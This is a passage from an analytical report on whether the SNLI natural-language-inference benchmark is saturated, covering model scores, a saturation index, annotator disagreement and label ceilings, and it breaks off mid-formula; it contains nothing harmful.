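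The smaller model's result means little, because after 2 trillion tokens of training it still scored no better than chance on SNLI, even with four worked examples. It therefore had no inflated score to detect. The evidence comes from the 70-billion-parameter model and does not directly cover the six models in the main comparison or any commercial model. Text overlap also doesn't show whether the label appeared next to the pair, which a model would need to memorise the answer.

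The smaller model fails, but the finished Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 70% or more. Small models apparently become able to do this task from a few examples only late in pretraining.

### Missing scores for newer models

Madaan and colleagues studied the subject because papers introducing new models had stopped reporting inference benchmarks. In November 2024, they wrote that the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which reported low scores on part of ANLI, was the only large language model paper to include one. This overlooks Google's 2022 PaLM paper, which also gave ANLI scores, but neither paper reported SNLI scores. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* describes the same gap in 2026 and connects it with the move to broader tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects.

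Developers thus stopped reporting inference scores before the current generation of models existed, when prompted models still trailed fine-tuned ones on SNLI. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) provides the closest substitute for current scores. It tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Each model labelled 1,000 SNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new human labels for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed. The zero-shot prompt listed the three labels without defining them and asked for a one-word answer.

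The 32 models agreed with the majority of the 100 human labels on 71.2% to 85.3% of the pairs, averaging 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Claude Opus 5 second, while one version of GPT-5.6 ranked 29th, behind many older models. The models' combined vote matched the human majority on 86.5% of the pairs, slightly more than the best single model.

These figures are well below 93%, but the pairs are much harder than SNLI as a whole. Madaan and colleagues tested six models on the same kind of pairs with the same kind of majority label, and none scored above 68%, so prompted models have improved a great deal. The results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier models were base models and the prompts differed.

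A model's score on a full SNLI evaluation set would depend mostly on the pairs outside ChaosNLI, which covers about 1,500 disputed pairs, or roughly 15% of the 9,800 or so in an evaluation set. A model that matched the original gold labels on 75% of the disputed pairs would need to match about 96% of the rest to reach 93% overall. Current models could probably do this. Even in 2024, the larger models that Madaan and colleagues tested were often almost perfect on pairs where the human labels were nearly unanimous. But this is an estimate that has not been tested.

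Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have also been only partly tested. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran seven openly available ones on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and recorded each model's preferred label before and after reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 76.6% before reasoning and from 75.0% to 77.8% afterwards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 59.6% to 77.2%, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS, which was the most accurate before reasoning, gained only about a percentage point.

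Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that another model had written. Accuracy on SNLI depended almost entirely on which model had written the reasoning. The gain evidently comes from what the reasoning contains about the sentence pair. Reasoning does not always help, though, since five of the seven models became less accurate with it on the MultiNLI part of the same dataset.

### Why prompted models score lower

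Part of the gap comes from ability. GPT-4o-mini scored 21 points higher than GPT-3.5-turbo with the same prompt and the same pairs, so a better model can make up for most of what a short prompt leaves out. The remaining 5 points between GPT-4o-mini and RoBERTa-large are harder to attribute to ability, because GPT-4o-mini is more capable in almost every other respect.

Fine-tuning also teaches SNLI's conventions, and its effect is clearest in a model that starts with almost no ability at the task. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter base model that had scored 34.3% on SNLI zero-shot, about the level of guessing. The fine-tuned model scored 89.7%, working from graphs of the simple statements in each sentence. The study attributes all of this competence to fine-tuning.

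The comparison between ELECTRA-small and GPT-4o-mini supports the same conclusion. ELECTRA-small scores higher on SNLI, where the captions are alike and the conventions matter a lot, and lower on the broader MultiNLI. However, fine-tuning teaches a model the conventions and also exposes it to the workers' habits of phrasing, some of which give away the label. None of these experiments separates the two effects.

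The prompts used by Aluguvelly, by Madaan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues name the three labels but don't define them or say that both sentences describe the same photo, which leaves it unclear when a hypothesis counts as neutral. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". The gold label is entailment, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B put 99.8% of its probability on neutral. Its explanation was that the man might be sweeping inside a building.

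The model's answer is defensible on a literal reading, but SNLI's labels follow ordinary readings. A model that requires strict proof will therefore answer neutral too often, and nothing in the prompt tells it to use a looser standard. But the model was not consistently strict. When Siegel and colleagues inserted the irrelevant word "greyish" before "building", its answer changed to entailment, with a probability of 93.8%.

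Li and colleagues found a milder instability when they changed the order of the three labels in their prompt. Across 31 models and 492 SNLI pairs, 1,127 answers changed, which is at most about 7%. In nine cases out of ten, the model switched to whichever of the other two labels had more human support, so most changes were to a label that people also favoured. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. None of these studies ran the obvious experiment of adding SNLI's definitions and its one-photo rule to the prompt and counting how many errors disappear.

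Doubtful gold labels are the weakest of the usual explanations for the gap, because fine-tuned and prompted models are scored against the same labels. Doubtful labels can widen the gap only if fine-tuning teaches a model which way SNLI's annotators tend to lean on unclear pairs. Fine-tuned models still miss some of these pairs. Zgreabăn and colleagues found 16 SNLI test pairs, out of 2,222, that every one of their fine-tuned models got wrong. Two thirds of these pairs and 14 similar ones from MultiNLI, taken together, had strongly divided labels. In one disputed pair, two people sign copies of books and the hypothesis says that they are signing "their latest novel". Three of the five annotators chose entailment, although the premise does not say that the books are novels, or recent, or their own.

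Madaan and colleagues tested the effect of the labels more directly by replacing the original gold labels of the ChaosNLI pairs with the majority label among the 100 new ones, which changed a quarter of the SNLI labels. The prompted models' scores moved by at most three points, from a loss of 1.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama to a gain of 3.0 for the largest Mistral model. The 405-billion-parameter Llama rose from 64.6% to 67.3%. These small changes suggest that bad labels were not the main reason for the models' errors.

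## What saturation means, and whether SNLI meets the definition

Calling a benchmark saturated can mean at least four different things:

- the best model scores as high as people do;
- the record has stopped rising;
- the best models' scores are too close together to show which model is better;
- models have mastered the task.

These claims are often true together, but none guarantees the others. SQuAD 2.0, in which models answer questions by selecting words from a passage, shows that the first can be true without the third. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) lists scores of 91.5% for RoBERTa-large and 86.8% for people. Yet SQuAD 2.0 had some of the hardest questions among the 29 datasets in the study, and its format was the best at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. The human score is probably low because an answer counts only if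 it matches the reference exactly, and two careful readers can pick slightly different words. Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the gap between RoBERTa and people correlated only weakly (0.21) with the room left for better models to stand out.

A record can also stop rising because people stop trying to beat it. The SNLI record did not change from 2021 to 2024, when few developers still reported inference scores. Comparing scores cannot show whether a high score amounts to mastery, because that depends on what the test measures.

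### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, build their definition on the claim about telling models apart. They call a benchmark saturated if it meets two conditions:

1. The top models' scores are statistically alike, meaning that the gaps between them are no larger than chance could produce.
2. Those scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling, which they infer from the scores observed so far.

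If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too coarse to separate them, and a later advance can spread the scores out again. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, is an example, since its top models are almost level at about 79% accuracy. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, name the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in model design.

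The definition does not consider human performance. Akhtar and colleagues argue that human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and that models can still differ after they pass human level. Vania and colleagues give no human score for SNLI.

The wording of the definition changed in 2026. In a February preprint, Akhtar and colleagues required that "future improvements are not possible". The conference version requires only that further improvements are not statistically distinguishable under the evaluation protocol. Under the older wording, SNLI was not saturated in 2021, because UnitedSynT5 later scored 94.7%. Under the newer wording, whether it was saturated depends on whether a gain of 1.6 points is statistically distinguishable.

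### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate from a benchmark's top five scores. The calculation starts from the standard error, an estimate of how far a score would typically move if somebody drew a new test of the same size. For a score s, written as a fraction, it is

SE(s) ≈ √(s(1 − s) ÷ m)

where m is the effective test size. In the textbook formula, m is simply n, the number of test items. Akhtar and colleagues use m = n^α instead and set α to 0.5, which makes m the square root of n. A test with 10,000 items then counts as a test with 100.

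The gap between first and fifth place has a standard error of its own, which combines the uncertainty of both scores:

SEΔ ≈ √(s₁(1 − s₁) ÷ m + s₅(1 − s₅) ÷ m)

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised score range R, the number of standard errors between first and fifth place:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SEΔ

The saturation index is

exp(−R²)

If all five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index drops to 0.37 when R is 1 and to 0.02 when R is 2. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if the index is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that.

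These formulas reproduce their reported values for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The top score is 99.2% and the fifth is 98.2%, so SEΔ is 0.0338, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

They also give a yes-or-no rule that treats top models as statistically alike if the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold. The rule does not fit the verbal levels well, because an R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of 0.02, which is "low" saturation. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, has an R of 1.23. Akhtar and colleagues say it separates models well, but under their rule its top five models are statistically alike.

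### The index for SNLI

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks, and nearly half came out as highly saturated. SNLI was not one of the 60, but the formulas work for any list of accuracy scores. The five highest scores in the Stanford NLP Group's table are 93.1%, 92.3%, 92.1%, 91.9% and 91.6%, and the test set has 9,824 labelled pairs.

The square root of 9,824 is about 99.1. For the top score, s(1 − s) is 0.931 × 0.069, or 0.0642, and for the fifth it is 0.916 × 0.084, or 0.0769. Their sum divided by 99.1 is 0.00142, and the square root of that is 0.0377, so the gap has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. The gap is 1.5 points, so R is 0.40 and the index is 0.85, which is high saturation.

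Using all 9,824 pairs in the formula reduces the standard error to 0.38 points, raises R to 3.96, and lowers the index to less than one in a million. First and fifth place are then clearly distinguishable, and SNLI is neither saturated nor stagnated.

The result also depends on which scores are included. Stanford invites additions only from papers that match or beat the current best, so the top of its table is largely a list of successive records, here from 2019 to 2021. Good results that set no record are mostly missing. *StructBERT* (2019) reports 91.7%, slightly above Stanford's fifth place, and Vania and colleagues list 92.7% for RoBERTa-large, which would rank second. Stanford's table also lacks UnitedSynT5, the 94.7% model from Banerjee and colleagues. It does include EFL's 93.1%, which is probably a development score. The table in this report shows how much each choice changes the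 result.

| Scores used | First and fifth place | R, counting 99 pairs | Index | R, counting 9,824 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's table | 93.1% and 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.85 (high) | 3.96 |
| without EFL | 92.3% and 91.3% | 0.26 | 0.94 (very high) | 2.55 |
| with RoBERTa-large at 92.7% | 93.1% and 91.9% | 0.32 | 0.90 (very high) | 3.19 |
| with UnitedSynT5 at 94.7% | 94.7% and 91.9% | 0.79 | 0.54 (moderate) | 7.86 |

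Adding or dropping one model can move SNLI by a level. At the full test size, the index is below 0.01 in every row, so the choice of scores matters much less than the choice of m.

### How much information the test pairs carry

Akhtar and colleagues take the square root for a practical reason. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With the full sizes, the few largest would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated mainly because they are large. When they set α to 1, which restores the full size, the ranking of the benchmarks stays much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep their verbal level. Most of the others move to a neighbouring level, while SNLI would drop three levels, from high to very low.

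That is a fair reason to compare benchmarks on a common scale, but it gives no grounds for thinking that SNLI's 9,824 pairs carry only as much information as 99 independent ones. Counting them that way makes EFL, at 93.1%, statistically similar to the 2016 decomposable attention model, at 86.8%, even though the older model makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The gap is only 1.5 standard errors, which falls short of the 1.96 the rule requires.

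When a test is small, finding no difference between two models is weak evidence that they perform equally well. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) concludes that experiments in language research commonly have too little statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that is really there. With 99 pairs, two models near the top of SNLI's table would have to differ by more than ten points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, warns that with 200 questions a finding of no significant difference "establishes very little" for some of its comparisons. The problem is worse for SNLI, whose effective size is 99.

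Some discount is still reasonable, because the pairs come in groups of three that share a premise and so are not fully independent. If each group carried no more information than one pair, the effective size would be about 3,300 and R would be 2.3, so first and fifth place would remain distinguishable. Flickr30k also has five captions per photo. If all five were in the test set and every pair about one photo counted as a single pair, about 650 would remain and R would drop to 1.0, too small to separate the two models. That assumption is extreme, since the workers wrote the three hypotheses to have three different labels, but it still leaves more than six times as many pairs as the square root does.

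A better reason for caution is that the same model can score differently each time someone fine-tunes it, and the standard error ignores this. Published SNLI scores for RoBERTa-large range from 90.8% in *Don't Learn, Ground* to Aluguvelly's 93.1%. Differences in the evaluation pairs may explain part of this 2.3-point spread, but it is wider than the 1.5 points between first and fifth place in Stanford's table. A single published score is therefore a less certain guide to a method than the size of the test set suggests. Training each model several times would show how much its score varies. The square root of the test size is a poor substitute for this measurement, because variation between training runs has no reason to grow as the test gets larger.

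Another feature of the formula pushes in the opposite direction. SEΔ treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests, but all the models answered the same pairs, and many of their mistakes coincide. McNemar's test uses this by looking only at the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* gives the smallest difference that such a test detects 80% of the time:

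(1.96 + 0.84) × √(d ÷ n)

Here d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right. The models in second and fifth place in Stanford's table score 92.3% and 91.6%. If their mistakes were unrelated, d would be about 15% and the smallest detectable difference 1.1 points, so the test would usually miss the 0.7-point gap between them. If d were only 5%, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.6 points, and the test would probably detect the gap. Stanford's table lists only total scores, so nobody can run the test from it.

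SNLI's test set is more sensitive than the default index suggests. Even without pairing, it can distinguish two models near the top if their scores differ by about three quarters of a point or more. Most of the late records beat the previous one by less than that. *StructBERT* claimed a new record for a gain of 0.4 points, about one standard error. It is fair to say that by 2019 SNLI could no longer reliably rank successive record holders, but it could still register a real improvement.

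### Evidence from single pairs

Vania and colleagues reached a similar view of SNLI by a method that needs no choice of effective test size. Item response theory, a framework from educational testing, estimates an ability θ for each model and several properties for each test item. The probability of a right answer is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models, and c is the chance of getting it right by guessing.

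Suppose a model has ability 2, and an item has a = 1 and c = ⅓, the chance of guessing correctly among three labels. If the item's difficulty is −2, the model gets it right 98.8% of the time and a slightly better model with ability 2.5 gets it right 99.3% of the time, so the item hardly separates them. If the difficulty is 2, the chances are 66.7% and 74.8%, and the item separates them much better. Vania and colleagues measured the slope of this curve at the ability of the best model they tested, ALBERT-XXL-v2, and called it the item's headroom.

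Vania and colleagues fitted the curves to the answers of 18 models, each at five stages of training, on 29 datasets. SNLI, MultiNLI and a small inference set called CommitmentBank had relatively low headroom, and they concluded that performance on these datasets was largely saturated. To test whether the method can anticipate results for stronger future models, they fitted the curves again without the four strongest models. The headroom scores from the two fits had a correlation of 95.5%, so the ranking did not depend much on including the best models of the day.

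Low headroom means that a typical SNLI pair gives little evidence about which of two strong models is better. Nearly ten thousand such pairs can still give a clear answer together, so this result is compatible with the large R at the full test size. The test is inefficient, though, because a smaller set of harder items would separate the same models.

### The best score as a stand-in for the ceiling

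For the second condition, Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. They chose it so that the method needs no outside estimate and anyone with the same leaderboard gets the same result. But this puts the best model at the ceiling whatever its score, so the second condition always holds.

The index has no term for the ceiling either. It measures how tightly the top scores cluster, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, though its best models get a fifth of the questions wrong, while MATH-500 has an index of 0.92 and its best model gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that clustering at a low score does not mean models have solved the task, and that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart because good estimates of the ceiling are rare.

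UnitedSynT5 has already raised the best SNLI score past what had looked like the limit. Estimating how much room is left therefore requires a ceiling that does not depend on model scores. That ceiling has to come from the labels, in particular from how many of them are wrong or open to dispute among careful readers.

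## Disagreement among annotators and the highest reachable score

A perfect reader would not score 100% on SNLI, because the gold labels in the test set are majority votes and another five annotators would sometimes have chosen a different label. The highest reachable score depends on how often that happens.

### How often the annotators agreed

All five labels matched on only 58.3% of the validated pairs. Bowman and colleagues report that an individual annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time and the writer's intended label 85.8% of the time.

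They also give Fleiss's kappa, which discounts the agreement that people would reach by guessing:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two annotators agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Pₑ is about one third here because the three labels are almost equally common. The overall kappa is 0.70, so P is about 80%. For a single label, the same calculation gives the chance that a second annotator repeats that label.

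| Label | Kappa | Chance that a second annotator repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 0.77 | 85% |
| entailment | 0.72 | 81% |
| neutral | 0.60 | 73% |

Annotators agree least on neutral, probably because it borders on both other labels. A hypothesis that is very likely but not certain looks like entailment to some readers, and a very unlikely one looks like contradiction. Models also do worst on neutral pairs. *DR-BiLSTM* (2018) reports that ESIM got 83.7% of the neutral test pairs right and 90.0% of both the entailment and the contradiction pairs.

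### Predicting a vote and casting one

Fine-tuned models score about 93%, above the 89.0% of the individual annotators. They can do this without reading any better than people, because a model's task is to predict the label most annotators chose, while each annotator gave only their own judgment.

Suppose that 60% of all readers would call a certain pair neutral and 40% would call it entailment. If five of them vote, the chance that entailment wins is

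10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

So the gold label is the minority's label about 32% of the time. If a fifth of the pairs in a test set are like this one and everybody agrees on the rest, a model that always predicts the label most readers prefer matches the gold label on all of the clear pairs and 68% of the others, for a score of about 94%. A person who labels pairs by their own reading matches the gold label on only 54% of the split pairs and scores about 91%. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for SNLI.

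The 89.0% is further complicated because each annotator voted on the gold label that Bowman and colleagues then compared them with, which makes a match more likely. The table gives the chance of matching the gold label for a model that always picks the more popular label, a new reader who had no vote, and one of the five voters.

| How readers split | Model | New reader | One of the five voters |
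|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 68% | 54% | 70% |
| 80/20 | 94% | 77% | 81% |

On a pair that splits annotators 60/40, an annotator scores higher than even a perfect model because the annotator's own vote helps decide the gold label. On an 80/20 pair, the perfect model scores 13 points higher than the annotator.

SNLI's votes look more like the 80/20 case. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports that 1,514 of the 10,000 development pairs got their label with exactly three votes. If the development set is typical, about 25% of pairs had four votes for their label. If readers split 80/20 on 60% of the pairs and all agreed on the other 40%, panels of five would be unanimous on 60% of pairs, split four to one on 25%, and split three to two on 15%. A voter would match the gold label 89% of the time. These figures are all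 close to the real ones. Under the same assumptions, a model that always picked the more popular label would score 96.5%. This is only a rough estimate of the ceiling, because other mixtures of splits might fit the votes equally well.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found in simulations that a model can score above the level of agreement between annotators, especially if the annotators are noisy. The idea that this agreement limits a model's score is nevertheless common.

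### Where the "human performance" figure comes from

Several papers from the late 2010s compare their models with an estimated human score on SNLI. *DR-BiLSTM* lists this score as 87.7% on the test set, defines it as the average accuracy of the five annotators against the gold labels, and cites *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (2017) by Gong, Luo and Zhang as the source. *DR-BiLSTM* also reports that recent deep learning models surpass human performance on the task. Gong and colleagues' network scored 88.0%.

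This number comes from the same calculation as Bowman and colleagues' 89.0%, done on the test pairs alone, so nobody took the test to produce it. It has the same two problems: it measures single votes, and the voters helped to set the answers. The table in *DR-BiLSTM* also gives a human score of 97.2% on the training pairs. That figure is even less informative, because most training pairs have only the writer's label, which is also used as the correct answer.

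A human score also depends on how researchers collect it. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of benchmarks, notes that pooling several crowd workers' answers gives a higher score than testing the workers individually. Despite these doubts, researchers still compare models with people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) repeats that models fine-tuned on corpora like SNLI generally reach human levels on held-out pairs, but adds that they remain well below people on inference across specialised subjects.

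Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, give the claim a firmer basis. They assume that every pair has a true label that nobody can observe, and work out limits on how often people and models find it. If two annotators are each right with probability a, and being right is not a matter of opposite strengths, both are right at least a² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so a can be at most the square root of their agreement rate. For a panel of K annotators the limit is

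a ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairings)

where the average includes each annotator paired with themselves. SNLI's agreement of about 80% gives an average of 84% for a panel of five, and a limit of 91.7%. Without the self-pairings, which Xu and colleagues drop in an approximate version, the limit is 89.4%.

Xu and colleagues show that a model's accuracy on the majority labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy, on the further assumption that where the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the majority's mistake. EFL's 93.1% is above both human limits, so on these assumptions it labels SNLI pairs more accurately than the average annotator. They conclude that some inference models are superhuman with high probability.

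The assumption about the model is doubtful for SNLI. A fine-tuned model learns from half a million labels by the same kind of crowd worker, so it could easily learn the crowd's habits, including the mistaken ones. Even if the assumption holds, the result concerns an average paid annotator making a quick choice, which is a lower standard than a careful reader. The argument also holds only if each pair has one true label.

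### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether each sentence pair has one true label, in which case disagreement is noise and enough votes should average it away. They took 500 pairs, 100 from each of five datasets including SNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

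For each pair they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what noise around a true value should look like. The other could use several bell curves if the ratings fell into separate clusters. Then they checked which model better predicted the ten held-out ratings. For most pairs one curve was enough. For 20% of them, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters tended to predict the held-out ratings better. New raters split in the same places as the earlier ones, which random mistakes would not produce. For one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

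In a second experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, ratings varied more when people had more context, even though context might be expected to help them imagine the same situation. The variance was 0.34 when people saw only two words, 0.41 with two sentences, and 0.56 with a full paragraph followed by a sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory because longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could account for some of the increase. The results still suggest that longer captions would not have resolved the disagreement among SNLI's annotators.

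Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also converted the slider ratings into SNLI's three labels. The new majority label matched the original on 79% of the SNLI pairs. These were training pairs, most of which have only the writer's own label, so the rate for test pairs is probably higher.

### A hundred labels per pair

Nie and colleagues' ChaosNLI labels cover the disputed part of SNLI, the 1,514 development pairs with only three votes for the gold label. About 40% of workers failed an entry test of five easy pairs, and the researchers hid more easy pairs among the real ones to catch workers who stopped paying attention.

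In one of the pairs whose majority label changed, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five voters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new voters split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

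The changed labels give a second estimate of the ceiling. There are 378 of them, a quarter of the disputed pairs and 3.8% of the labelled development set. A reader who always gave the label most people prefer would be marked wrong on those pairs and score about 96%, or a little less if some labels with four or five votes are also wrong. This agrees with the estimate from the vote counts. The best published scores, 93.1% for EFL and 94.7% for UnitedSynT5, are therefore roughly 1.5 to 3 points below the ceiling.

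The ceiling could be somewhat higher for a fine-tuned model, which may have learned which way SNLI's annotators lean on unclear pairs. The new voters may also have followed slightly different rules. Nie and colleagues print a short version of the instructions, in which voters judge whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a context. It does not mention a photo.

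Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels each for 200 of the disputed pairs, all from new annotators. The table compares these annotators' majority label with four models on the disputed SNLI pairs. The Flan-UL2 row comes from *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023), and the Llama row from Madaan and colleagues.

| Who labels the pairs | Match with old gold label | Match with new majority |
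|---|---|---|
| 100 other people, by majority | 77.5% | 94% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Flan-UL2, prompted | 73.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 64.6% | 67.3% |

RoBERTa-large scores less than three points below the majority of a hundred people on the old labels, a difference that could be chance with only 200 pairs, but 15 points below it on the new labels. The old labels on these pairs were too unreliable to show the difference between a good model and a crowd. Newer models have narrowed the gap, and the best one in Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison reached 85.3% against the new majority.

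Most of the remaining errors on SNLI probably come from the disputed pairs. If a model with 93.1% accuracy misses a quarter of them, as RoBERTa-large did, they account for about 380 of its 680 errors. Nie and colleagues grouped the disputed SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by how strongly the 100 voters agreed, and found that accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. They question whether competing over the last few points is useful.

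Madaan and colleagues found something similar when they read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had got wrong. All 40 left some room for interpretation. In one, the premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but Llama chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 annotators.

### Mistakes and legitimate differences

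A minority vote can be a mistake or a reading the voter would defend, and we can't tell which from vote counts alone. Nie and colleagues' screened workers gave the expected label only about 92% of the time, even on pairs where more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, so careless or mistaken votes are fairly common.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors, where someone assigns a label for an invalid reason, from label variation, where people assign different labels for valid reasons. Four annotators labeled 500 MultiNLI pairs and explained each label. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, was valid. A label counts as an error if the people who gave it no longer accept any of their own explanations for it.

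For the woman with headphones, this method would ask an annotator who chose entailment to explain why. The annotator might say that people wear headphones to listen to music, then drop that reason after reading someone else's point that she could be hearing a podcast. The method's weakness is that it depends on people being willing to change their minds, so a stubborn annotator's mistake is still counted as variation.

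Two rounds of expert work are expensive, so Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) used language models for both in *EVADE*. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote explanations for the same 500 pairs and then scored how well each one supported its label. At first the models justified too many labels, nearly all three on every pair, while the human annotators had used 1.76 per pair on average. The models gave most explanations high scores when they judged them one at a time, but were more critical when they saw the competing explanations together.

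Discarding the low-scoring explanations brought the spread of labels closer to that of the 100 ChaosNLI voters. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data also matched human opinion better than models fine-tuned on data checked by people. This is a useful way to clean training data, but it is weak evidence that language models can spot human mistakes, because many of the labels they removed must have been ones they had proposed themselves and no annotator had used.

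Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement with several sources of error. In the basic form of their model, the label that annotator i gives to pair j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ is the difficulty of the pair, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. A fuller version adds a term for the interaction between annotator and pair, and lets each annotator have their own true label. They found evidence of all these effects in the VariErr data. The same analysis is not possible for SNLI because each annotator labelled a pair only once, so a passing slip cannot be distinguished from a settled opinion.

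The 378 changed labels in SNLI's development set include both plain errors and close calls, where any five annotators could have produced either label. Relabeling fixes the errors, but for the close calls it only replaces one arbitrary answer with another.

### What corrected labels do to scores

Two studies from 2026 relabelled other benchmarks and measured the effect. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) checked the 275 validation problems of FOLIO. Each problem has a short story, a conclusion, a label similar to one of SNLI's three, and a translation of the sentences into logical formulas. The reviewers found mistakes in the formulas of 42.5% of the problems.

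Models' accuracy at translating sentences into logic rose when they were scored against corrected formulas. Google's Gemma 4 went from 50.9% to 74.2%, Alibaba's Qwen3 from 47.5% to 58.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. The strongest model gained most, as one would expect if errors in the reference formulas mainly penalise good solutions. The change in scoring does not explain the whole increase, because the models also received a corrected list of symbols to use in the second test.

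These are translation scores, and the study does not report how accuracy on the inference labels changed. The reviewers corrected 17 of those labels, which they report as 8.4% of the dataset, although 17 out of 275 is 6.2%. Both figures are higher than the 3.8% of labels that changed in SNLI, where the changes came from a majority vote rather than an expert check.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a benchmark that other researchers had already corrected once. It tests whether a system can pick the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as the river or the money sense of "bank". The team used a panel of models to pick out suspicious labels, had three lexicographers review these independently, and made a change when two of the three agreed on it. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer.

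On the corrected version, the best model scored 95.6% and the top three model families were statistically tied, so cleaning the labels confirmed that the leading models had reached about the same level. The procedure may also favour the models, because a wrong label that they agree with would not look suspicious, so no lexicographer would see it.

The lexicographers themselves had a kappa of only 0.537 on the hard items. When Philippov and colleagues merged the finest distinctions between senses, agreement among experts and the accuracy of the models went up. So part of the shortfall came from distinctions that were too fine for people to judge reliably. SNLI's border between entailment and neutral could be a similar case, since readers have to separate "definitely" from "almost certainly".

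Their most useful result for SNLI came from having frontier models relabel a standard training corpus. They retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing the systems' design, and scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Most of SNLI's training labels have never had a second check either, so relabelling them may bring a similar gain. The labels in SNLI's test set would still limit the score of a model trained this way.

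### Scoring models against the spread of human labels

Both Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and Nie and colleagues propose to stop treating the majority label as the answer. They would compare the probabilities that a model gives to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. Nie and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, the distance is

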